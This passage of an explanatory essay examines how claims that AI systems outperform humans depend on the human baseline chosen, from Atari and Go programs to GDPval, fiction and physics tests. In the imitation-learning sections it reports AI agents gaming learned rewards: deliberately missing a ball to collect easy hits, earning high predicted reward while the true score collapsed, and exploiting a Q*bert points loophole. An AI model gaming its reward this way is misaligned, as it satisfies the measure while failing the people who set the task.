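In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. They reported that it reached a level comparable to that of a professional games tester, one person whose job was to test games rather than compete at them. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing. DQN had the same five-minute limit in the test,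 but it had trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days.

Games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert the results to a human-normalized score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

human-normalized score = 100% × (AI score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A result of 0% equals the random score, which is what a program earns by choosing its moves at random, and 100% equals the tester's score. Many papers call any result above 100% "superhuman".

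Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, described the same tester's scores as a beginner baseline and proposed using world records instead. The difference is easy to see in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Random play scores 1.5 points, the tester averaged 30.5 and the record was 864. The researchers' own program averaged 175.47:

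against the tester: (175.47 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5) = 600%

against the record: (175.47 − 1.5) / (864 − 1.5) = 20%

The same program is therefore six times as good as one person and a fifth as good as another. Rainbow, an earlier program, had a median score across all the games of about 200% on the tester's scale and 4.2% on the record scale.

On the tester's scale, the median world record is 4,400%. The median is a better guide than the average to how far the tester was from the best players. The average is 99,300%, and about 85% of that comes from Video Pinball, where the tester scored only 1,947 points more than random play and the record is 89 million.

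A world record is also an odd standard for a program's typical performance, because it is the best single game anyone has submitted, perhaps after years of attempts, while the program's score is an average over 100 games. A program could fall far short of the record and still play better than nearly everyone. We can learn little from either baseline about how the program compares with an ordinary enthusiast, who has practiced for more than two hours but holds no records.

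Time limits also affect how programs compare with people. Many papers stop each game after five or 30 minutes, but people set the records over several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues' program beat none of the 58 records when they stopped it after five minutes, one when they stopped it after 30 minutes, and four with practically no limit. In three of those four games, it was still scoring after 100 hours. The program has a real advantage over people there, but part of that advantage is that it doesn't need sleep.

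### The same tester, a decade later

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind reported a program that beat the human baseline in all 57 games of a standard Atari collection, and called its performance superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objected that this was misleading because the baseline was far below the best human play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a later program averaged 11,236% on a scale based on a human tester's scores, while world records averaged 123,000%, though a few games with extreme scores can dominate both averages.

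Researchers still use the original baseline. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses the 2015 scores as fixed references for 26 games, which is reasonable for putting different games on a common scale. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) also calls any score above the professional baseline "superhuman". *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) instead distinguishes average from best human scores and reserves "superhuman" for results above the best.

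An old baseline is especially weak evidence when the game has changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested programs on altered Atari games but reused the human scores from the originals, assuming that the changes would barely affect an expert. The paper concedes that testing people on the altered games would have been correct. Readers can still use its percentages to see which program copes better with the changes, but comparing the programs with people depends on the assumption about experts.

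### Learning from one person's games

DQN had no demonstrators, since it learned from the score alone. For *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) recorded one person playing 42 Atari games, three to 12 times each, for up to 20 minutes at a time. Their program, DQfD, first learned from these recordings and then practiced on its own. It had access to the score during both stages.

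A later paper describes this person as "an expert game tester", much like the description of the 2015 tester, but the two sets of results are very different:

| Game | 2015 tester, average | DQfD's demonstrator, worst to best | World record in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | −12 to 0 | 21 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 17 to 79 | 864 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 70,375 to 74,456 | 101,800 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 31,781 to 55,021 | 290,090 |
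| Q*bert | 13,455 | 80,700 to 99,450 | 2,400,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 32,300 to 34,900 | 1,219,200 |

The longer time limit may explain some of the demonstrator's higher scores, but not the losses at Pong. A program that scored 10,000 at Ms. Pac-Man would count as "superhuman" by the 2015 baseline, even though its score would be less than a third of the demonstrator's lowest.

Hester and colleagues report that DQfD beat the demonstrator's best score in 14 of the 42 games, although their published averages put it slightly behind in one of these, Amidar. Comparing the program's average score with a person's best is a demanding test, but that average comes from the program's best stretch of training. A model trained only to imitate the demonstrator did not beat the demonstrator's best score in any game.

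The demonstrations explain only part of DQfD's success. A similar program that never saw them beat the person's best score in 12 of the 42 games, including 11 of the 14 where DQfD did, so in most of those 14 games practice with the score was enough. Hero is an exception. DQfD averaged 106,000 points there, compared with the person's best of 99,000, while the program without demonstrations averaged about 22,000. The recordings probably showed DQfD parts of the game that it would rarely have reached by trial and error, and it then used practice to improve on what it had seen.

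### Replacing the score with comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hid the game's score from their program to mimic tasks that have no score. They started from the same person's recordings in nine games. As the program practiced, a judge compared pairs of clips of its play, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons.

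The program surpassed the demonstrator in Pong and Enduro, which the researchers called superhuman performance. The demonstrator was weak at both games, losing by eight points on average in Pong and never winning. Beating this person at Pong is a very low standard, although the program's score of about 19 was also higher than the 2015 tester's. In Breakout, the program's average was also slightly above the demonstrator's best game, but its results varied widely between runs.

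In most of these experiments, the judge was a program that chose whichever clip had earned more points. This let the researchers run many trials, but it also gave the learner indirect information about the score. In some trials, human contractors judged the clips instead, and the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors had favored hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, so it could be worthwhile for the learner to miss the ball on purpose and get an easy hit after the restart.

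Ibarz and colleagues also trained a new program with a finished reward model that received no further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the program learned to earn high predicted rewards while its actual game score collapsed. When judges kept comparing clips during training, they could mark down such tricks as they appeared.

### How rankings let a learner go beyond its examples

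A system can also beat a demonstrator by inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do. Suppose three recorded drives cover one, two and three miles, and someone ranks the longer drives higher. A model that copies the best drive will cover about three miles. A reward model fitted to the ranking may learn that every extra mile is good, and training a program on that reward will encourage it to continue past three miles.

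*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used this idea in a method called T-REX. Its reward model assigns a number to each screen and adds up the numbers over a stretch of play. Training uses the same formula as WebGPT's reward model to adjust the numbers until stretches from higher-ranked games tend to have higher totals. A second program then learns to play for the highest total.

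The main tests of T-REX used eight Atari games, and the demonstrators were programs at different stages of training rather than people. The researchers ranked 12 recordings of each game by their true scores. T-REX outscored the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that recording's score in four.

The method can fail because several explanations may fit the same ranking. If the drives that covered more distance also took more time, then "stay on the road as long as possible" explains the ranking just as well as "go far", and a car could satisfy it by driving in circles. Similarly, in Pong, the learned reward favored long, close games. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, although the best demonstration had earned 13,235 points.

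T-REX had its largest success in Q*bert, where it scored 32,346 points, about 40 times the best demonstration's score. It did so by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. But the learned reward predicted the game's true score poorly, so the result is weak evidence that T-REX had inferred what its demonstrators wanted.

T-REX needs someone to rank the recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed this step with a method called D-REX. It trains a model to imitate the demonstrations, then replaces 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the model's moves with random ones. It assumes that more random moves mean worse play, so it can rank the results without a person. D-REX did better than the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games, again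 with partly trained programs as demonstrators. It failed at Pong, and in Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

The same paper proves a condition under which a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrators:

best possible score − demonstrators' average score > training gap + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − γ)

The training gap measures how far the learner's behavior is from the best possible play. The largest reward error is the most that the learned reward is wrong about any one screen. The number γ, slightly below 1, sets how much later points count. If γ is 0.99, the formula multiplies the reward error by 200, so even small errors can remove the guarantee. A learner may still succeed without meeting the condition. Weak demonstrators are easier to beat because they leave more room for improvement, so the left side is larger for them and zero for a perfect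 demonstrator.

| System | Demonstrators | Guidance besides the demonstrations | Games in which it beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD | One person | The game's score | 14 of 42 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | The same person | Comparisons of clips, mostly by a program that knew the score | 2 of 9 |
| T-REX | Partly trained programs | Rankings based on the score | 7 of 8 |
| T-REX | Novice human players | Rankings based on the score | 3 of 5 |
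| D-REX | Partly trained programs | Rankings made by adding random moves | 6 of 7 |

The high success rates of T-REX and D-REX partly reflect how poorly their demonstrators played. The best Seaquest recording given to T-REX scored 600 points, while the 2015 tester averaged 42,055. T-REX and D-REX each beat the tester's score in only two of the eight games, Breakout and Q*bert. The papers also report the best of three training runs, so luck raises the learners' scores somewhat.

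Of the demonstrators in these tests, the novice players are most like the ordinary people whose work a company might train on. T-REX beat their best games at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not at Ms. Pac-Man or Montezuma's Revenge. In a separate test, crowd workers watched videos of the programs playing and ranked them. They ordered pairs correctly between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still did better than the demonstrator in five of eight games. So T-REX can outperform its demonstrator even when the rankings contain many mistakes, provided they are right more often than not.

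It is less clear that these methods would work for harder tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that adding random moves may not always make play worse in more complex settings. For example, a player stuck in a corner might escape by moving at random. It also notes that both methods train on a fixed reward, which may be unreliable in situations the demonstrations never covered. Ibarz and colleagues found the same weakness when they stopped updating their reward model.

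### AlphaGo against the best professionals

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also began by imitating people, but it competed against much stronger players than the Atari programs did. It learned to predict expert moves from 30 million examples, mostly by strong players on an internet Go server. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes how DeepMind used this model as the starting point for reinforcement learning. The program then played versions of itself, with the result of each game as the reward. It also searched through possible continuations before choosing a move.

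In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five games of a formal match. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the most successful players in the world, four games to one. Lee represented top human play far better than an Atari tester with two hours' practice. He had two hours of thinking time per game, plus extra time for his final moves, and the match had a million-dollar prize.

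Five games are a small sample. If two players are equally strong, a given one will win at least four of five games about 19% of the time. The evidence that AlphaGo had surpassed the best players became much stronger in 2017, when an improved version won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals and then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. These results show that AlphaGo was better than professionals who played more or less normally, though people have since beaten other strong Go programs with unusual play.

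None of these opponents was an AlphaGo demonstrator in any important sense, and the demonstrations turned out to be unnecessary. Later in 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, and it beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. AlphaGo's strength therefore came mainly from practice with a reliable measure of success, combined with search, rather than from averaging away people's mistakes, which explained the strength of the chess models trained on weaker players.

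### AlphaStar and the dispute over speed

Go players take turns, and both see the whole board. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build and command armies, both act at the same time and each sees only part of the map. A player can therefore win by seeing more of the map or acting faster than the opponent.

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II first from recordings of human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. In December 2018, it beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to none each. The matches used one map and one of the game's three factions, which TLO didn't normally play. The players also faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they had little chance to find a weakness and use it again.

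DeepMind said that AlphaStar had no advantage in speed. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Critics answered that it made short bursts of more than 1,000 actions per minute during battles. They also noted that people make many redundant clicks, while nearly every AlphaStar action could be useful. Both sides' figures can be correct, because an average over a whole game doesn't show how fast AlphaStar acted in the few seconds that decide a battle.

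The other dispute was over the camera. A person has to move the view around the map, but AlphaStar could see all of its own units and every visible enemy unit at once. DeepMind replied that the program shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals, and that a version with a human-style camera was almost as strong in internal tests. A version with that camera then lost a live game to MaNa in January 2019. DeepMind had trained it for only seven days, so we can't tell from one loss how much the camera mattered.

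Later that year, DeepMind tested AlphaStar under stricter conditions, which TLO had approved. It had to use the in-game camera, could take no more than 22 separate actions in any five seconds, and played all three factions on the game's public servers. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, while a version trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84%. This answered much of the criticism about speed and vision, but it supported a narrower claim than the matches had seemed to, because the strongest professionals are in the remaining 0.2%.

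### Fair for what purpose?

Rodrigo Canaan and colleagues reviewed disputes over whether matches between humans and game-playing systems were fair in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019). They distinguished several kinds of fairness, including what each side can perceive, how quickly and precisely it can act, how much experience it has had, what knowledge it starts with, and how much computing power it uses. A match can be fair in one of these respects and very unfair in another, so calling a system "human-level" leaves out which conditions were equal.

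Restricted rules raise a similar problem. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in two straight games. Both teams had to choose from 17 characters, while the full game had more than 100. The professionals had spent years learning how the characters work together, and much of that knowledge was useless in the match. OpenAI had already responded to complaints about speed by slowing the program's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds, and reported no visible change in how it played. That is some evidence that speed doesn't explain its wins, but not evidence of how it would have done with the full set of characters.

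Whether a restriction matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a program can beat a professional by any means, quick reactions count as part of its ability, just as they do for a human player. If the claim is that it has better strategy, its speed has to be close to a person's. Even the stricter AlphaStar test was an uneven comparison of how well programs and people learn, since DeepMind's earlier versions had each practiced for up to 200 years of game time.

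## Do the claims hold when the humans are experienced professionals?

Lee Sedol was a much harder test for AlphaGo than a games tester would have been. Since 2025, researchers have compared language models with people chosen for their skill in office work, fiction and medicine, and have checked models' physics calculations against those of experts. These people were generally not the models' demonstrators.

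### GDPval and fourteen years of experience

GDPval is the OpenAI test behind the claim that GPT‑5.2 outperformed industry professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write the tasks. Those it accepted had at least four years' experience, with an average of 14 years, and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz.

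Each professional wrote a request based on work they had done, supplied any necessary files and produced the finished product. In one task, the concierge of a private golf club in Hawaii needs an illustrated guide to booking stays for prospective members. The professionals estimated that half of the tasks would take a professional four hours or more, and the longest about 600 hours.

The professionals who wrote the tasks also produced the work that the models' output was compared with, which gave the human side some advantages. They chose work they knew well, and reviewers checked each task about five times and sent it back for changes. The human entries may therefore have been better than what the same people produce on an ordinary day. Patwardhan and colleagues add that the professionals' pay did not depend on how the models performed.

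People graded work on only 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the human and the models, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. The experienced professionals won the other 52.4% outright, so in 2025 they were still ahead of the best model in the test. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the model's figure. The first version of the paper described 47.6% as "just over half", which a later version corrected to "just under half".

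### Disagreements and bad failures

The graders often disagreed. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and ½ for a tie, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Average agreement was 71%, compared with the 50% that graders would reach by flipping coins. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easiest to tell apart from a professional's, and lower for the strongest. The graders could also sometimes guess who had done the work. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

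OpenAI then asked other professionals to look again at outputs from GPT‑5 that had lost. Their ratings fell into roughly these groups:

| Rating of GPT‑5's losing output | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Usable, but weaker than the human's | 48% |
| Better than the human's after all | 23% |
| Unfit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
| Catastrophic if used | 3% |

"Catastrophic" covered mistakes such as giving the wrong diagnosis, insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT‑5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these catastrophic losses made up at most about 2% of its outputs. That rate may be tolerable for a golf club's booking guide but unacceptable for a nurse's instructions. The exercise covered only GPT‑5's losses, so it can't show whether the professionals made such mistakes more or less often.

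### Everything in one prompt

A GDPval prompt contains the full request, and the model responds once and can't ask questions. Professionals rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Much of a real job is finding out what a client wants, which file is current and whom to ask, and the test leaves out most of that work.

To test how much the detail in the prompts mattered, OpenAI shortened them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT‑5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But no new professionals attempted the shortened tasks, and some might have struggled too, so the experiment doesn't show that people need detailed prompts less than GPT‑5 does.

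Models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as the tasks got longer.

A comparison of working time shows why win rates matter even to someone who only wants to save money. GPT‑5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, who needed 404 minutes on average for the 220 tasks. But someone has to check the output, which took 109 minutes, and redo the task when the output isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that this would happen whenever the model failed to win, or 61% of the time:

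4 minutes for the model + 109 for checking + 0.61 × 404 for redoing ≈ 360 minutes

On these assumptions, using GPT‑5 makes the professional only about 1.12 times as fast. The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because many of the losing outputs were usable or needed only small repairs. But it leaves out catastrophic mistakes that nobody catches.

### The 2026 scores

Models improved quickly after the first GDPval results. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74% wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The professionals' work won 15.1% of comparisons with GPT‑5.5, so GPT‑5.5 won more often than it lost unless more than two-thirds of the comparisons were ties.

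This is much stronger evidence that models can match or beat professionals on tasks like these than the 2025 result was. It doesn't show that professionals lost ground on the rest of their jobs. OpenAI also published the prompts and files for the 220 tasks in 2025, so later models may have been trained on them, or their developers may have paid special attention to such work.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also note that OpenAI was evaluating its own models. They trust the upward trend in GDPval scores more than any single score. OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a reasonable concern, though a rival's model came first in OpenAI's original test.

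The newest scores are Elo ratings, as used in chess, instead of the rate at which models beat professionals. In July 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) omitted that win rate and listed scores on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2026) says this version set human performance at 1,000 and used a changing panel of AI models as judges. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760.

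If these ratings follow the usual Elo formula, they imply a win rate of about 99% against the human work for both models. That is higher than 84.9%, but the two scales don't agree well. GPT‑5.5's rating of 1,494 implies a 94% win rate, while the 962 for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro implies 45%, slightly worse than the professionals. In OpenAI's own test, Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied 67.3% of the time. Differences in the judges, the software around the models or the rules for ties could each explain part of the gap.

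AI judges warrant some caution here. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT‑5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. It agreed with the experts less often when it graded capable OpenAI models.

By November 2026, the test no longer had even a human reference point. The version in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets its scale by giving an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. This is a sensible way to compare new models with one another. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT‑6 Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT‑5.6 Sol, after working through about half as many steps per task. Neither model's rating shows how it compares with a professional today.

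### Trained writers imitating famous authors

People agree less about the quality of fiction than about the quality of most office work, so the choice of judges matters more. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, which award the highest degree in creative writing. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

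The researchers gave GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers, along with some examples. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned (further trained) a version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

The judges were 28 MFA-trained readers, who had also written passages but never judged their own, and 516 college-educated readers hired online. They compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, on how well each matched the author's style and, separately, how well each was written.

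Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two passages to choose from, this squares the ordinary odds:

odds ratio = (AI win rate / human win rate)²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 2.9 times as often as the human one, or 74% of the time. Converting all the ratios in this way gives these approximate AI win rates:

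| Model and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, matching the style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, matching the style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% | 70% |

When the AI was only prompted, general readers judged its writing better than that of trained writers, but MFA-trained readers did not. The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another much more about the quality of the passages, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. People can reasonably enjoy different things, so this doesn't make the general readers wrong. A literary magazine and a company selling light fiction could draw opposite conclusions from the same test.

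After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's passages. The MFA-trained readers, of whom there were only 28, had a modest preference on quality (95% interval about 52% to 63%) and a much clearer one on style. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed habits these readers disliked, such as heavy use of clichés. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

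The fine-tuned model was trained to reproduce the famous authors' books, so those authors were its demonstrators and the MFA writers were only its opponents. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not ask readers to compare the model's imitation of Han Kang with a passage by Han Kang, so the study provides no evidence that the model wrote better than its demonstrators. A model could beat the MFA writers just by imitating a more accomplished writer fairly well.

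The fine-tuned model had also trained on everything its target author had published, which should help a lot in a test of imitation. An MFA writer may have spent years developing a different voice. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task required more than mimicry because writers had to compose an original scene from a detailed description. That argument is a fair defense of the quality ratings but a weaker defense of the style ratings.

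The passages were also much shorter than a story or a novel. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the MFA writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 pays only for raw text, which someone would still have to turn into a book with a coherent plot. The study's models are now old, so its weak results for prompting may not apply to current ones.

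### Physicians without a search engine

One of the largest gaps between AI and professionals is in medicine. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nori and colleagues tested a system that coordinates language models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of cases, depending on its configuration, while the 21 physicians in the study averaged 20%.

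The physicians were practicing professionals, but they weren't allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues. They were also generalists, while the journal's cases are unusually hard to diagnose. In ordinary practice, a generalist with such a patient would look things up and probably refer the patient to a specialist. The 20% figure therefore measures how well these physicians could diagnose unfamiliar cases alone, which is a small part of their normal work.

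Better conditions would have to quadruple the physicians' accuracy to close the gap. A search engine seems unlikely to help that much, though a specialist in the relevant disease may be more likely to. The study tested neither, so it's unknown how much of the gap would remain. The researchers were also connected with Microsoft and were evaluating a Microsoft system, which is another reason for an independent replication.

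The system was tested against the physicians, not trained on their demonstrations. The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, on hard published cases, the system was far better at naming the disease than a generalist working alone. A physician in a clinic also has to notice which patients have something unusual, when most don't. Because the test included only unusual cases, it can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one.

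### When the answer key is wrong

GDPval and the fiction study compared the model's work with a person's, so a human mistake could help the model win. Many other tests use an expert's answer as the key, so a model loses a point for a correct answer if the expert was wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests theoretical physics with 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas such as quantum field theory, cosmology and fluid flow. The problems adapt known methods to new cases, and their answers are hard to guess. The researchers estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem without AI in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighboring field would need considerably longer.

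GPT‑6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of $2.33, using web search and code execution but no human hints. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases.

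Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions they corrected, but an invented number shows how much this can matter. Suppose four of the 50 original solutions were wrong, and Astra's one real mistake was on a different problem:

| | Score against the original key | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' solutions | 50 of 50 (100%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Astra | 45 of 50 (90%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |

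The original answer key would have made the specialists look perfect and Astra clearly worse, even though Astra made fewer mistakes. Even a perfect solver could score no more than 92% against that key. As a model improves, errors in the key account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

Other tests had far more faulty answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports an expert review of a 50-question test in condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. Specialists had written the test, yet the reviewers found errors in 30 of its questions. After they corrected 29 and dropped one, GPT‑5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%.

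The same researchers examined physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test experts wrote to be very difficult. They traced 86 of 98 apparent failures to faulty questions, four to faulty grading and only eight to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's average score from 47% to 79%. Some of that increase is automatic, since removing questions a model failed raises its score regardless of why it failed them. The repaired test is better evidence because the model still had to answer nearly all the questions.

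Rechecking an answer key only where a strong model disagrees with it can also favor the model. If Astra and a specialist make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. Independent slips in a long numerical calculation are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer, but a match is more likely if both rely on the same faulty formula in a published paper. The fair procedure is to also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree. Chandra and colleagues also accepted more than one answer to two problems after noticing that the wording left some conventions open.

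These concerns matter little when the score is 49 out of 50, although the researchers ran each model only once. The Wilson interval described earlier gives a range of about 90% to 99.6% for the true success rate on similar problems.

Comparing Astra with physicists is harder because no one took the test under the same conditions as Astra. The specialists had an easier job in some respects. Many adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they could reuse their code, and some used AI to help solve their problems. But they may also have been less careful than with results they intended to publish. Their mistakes show that even specialists get such calculations wrong, but they don't provide a human baseline.

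The specialists were Astra's demonstrators only in a loose sense. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems, including some that depend on formulas from particular research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. So Astra had probably learned from papers by some of the people whose solutions it later corrected.

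The researchers say that the best models now match world experts in calculation and may already surpass them. They don't make the same claim about physics research as a whole, which also requires choosing an interesting question and turning it into a calculation. In their experience, models asked to invent problems dwell on uninteresting details and have trouble switching to an easier but worthwhile question when the first is too hard. The specialists had already chosen the questions and turned them into calculations before Astra received the problems.

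## How much does the human score depend on time, pay, tools and selection?

To get the human baseline that the physics test lacked, researchers have to give people the test and decide whom to recruit, how much time and pay to give them, which tools to allow and how to combine their answers into one score. These choices can change whether the AI or the humans score higher.

### How often researchers test people

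*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 32.4% of the papers included a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Tests without a human baseline can rank models against one another but can't support claims about how models compare with people.

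In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used measurement research to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 existing ones. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between AI and human performance robustly.

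*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities, asks for some of the missing details. Developers who use a human baseline should say who the participants were and how they recruited them, give the participants' results, note any differences between the human and AI tests, and explain how they motivated participants to perform. Developers without a baseline should say why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it with a poor baseline, but readers could then see that the baseline was poor.

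### Two groups of experts, two scores

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected published human scores in order to place people and models on one scale. The baseline for one test came from three volunteers, and for another from nine people. Even on the same test, scores vary widely with who took it:

| Test | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Experts with or pursuing a PhD in the field | 81.2% |
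| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with or pursuing a PhD in another field | 21.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| MATH | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Experts, as estimated by the test's makers | 89.8% |
| MMLU | Crowd workers | 34.5% |

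A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond beats OpenAI's experts but loses to the experts whose answers helped determine which questions were included. This selection probably explains part of the gap between the two groups. The test's makers kept questions on which their own experts agreed and which most outsiders got wrong, while OpenAI's experts had no part in the selection. The selection also affects the outsiders' score, which at 21.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

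MMLU's makers estimated the expert score rather than measuring it, so a model that scores 91% has only beaten their estimate of how well experts would do.

### More time

People with two hours per summary beat recent models, as described earlier, while freelancers with fifteen minutes only tied with a much older one. Those studies also used different texts and models, so they don't isolate the effect of time. Programming contests show that effect more clearly because they record each contestant's best score as the contest goes on.

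*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares people with AI agents on contests from the Japanese website AtCoder. In these contests, people keep improving their solutions to a problem with no known best answer. The agents are programs, built on language models, that can write code, test it and try again.

To judge whether an agent was making good use of its time, they worked out how much it could gain just by starting over repeatedly and keeping the best result. The best-of-n formula extends to a contest in which one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m attempts of the same quality:

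chance that the best of n beats the best of m = n / (n + m)

lead in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(n / m)

If two equally good contestants learn nothing between attempts, one who makes twice as many attempts as the other wins two-thirds of the time, a lead of 120 rating points. One who makes ten times as many wins 91% of the time, a lead of 400 points. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should improve faster than this. The agents in the study often did at first, but as their budgets grew toward 100 million tokens, continuing helped them less than starting over would have. By contrast, in seven contests lasting 10 to 14 days, strong human contestants gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before.

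In one contest, researchers compared people with AI agents by elapsed time. The agents, built on GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, worked for up to 72 hours. They improved quickly and then leveled off, while people kept improving for days. The top ten contestants eventually overtook both agents, but would have lost if the contest had ended early enough.

Liu and colleagues looked at the top 10 and the top 50 contestants, which probably exaggerates how much extra time helps a typical contestant, because someone who got stuck on the third day was unlikely to finish that high. The agents might have done better if the researchers had restarted them when they stopped improving. In a separate experiment, three shorter sessions beat one long session that used the same number of tokens.

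### Two minutes per scene

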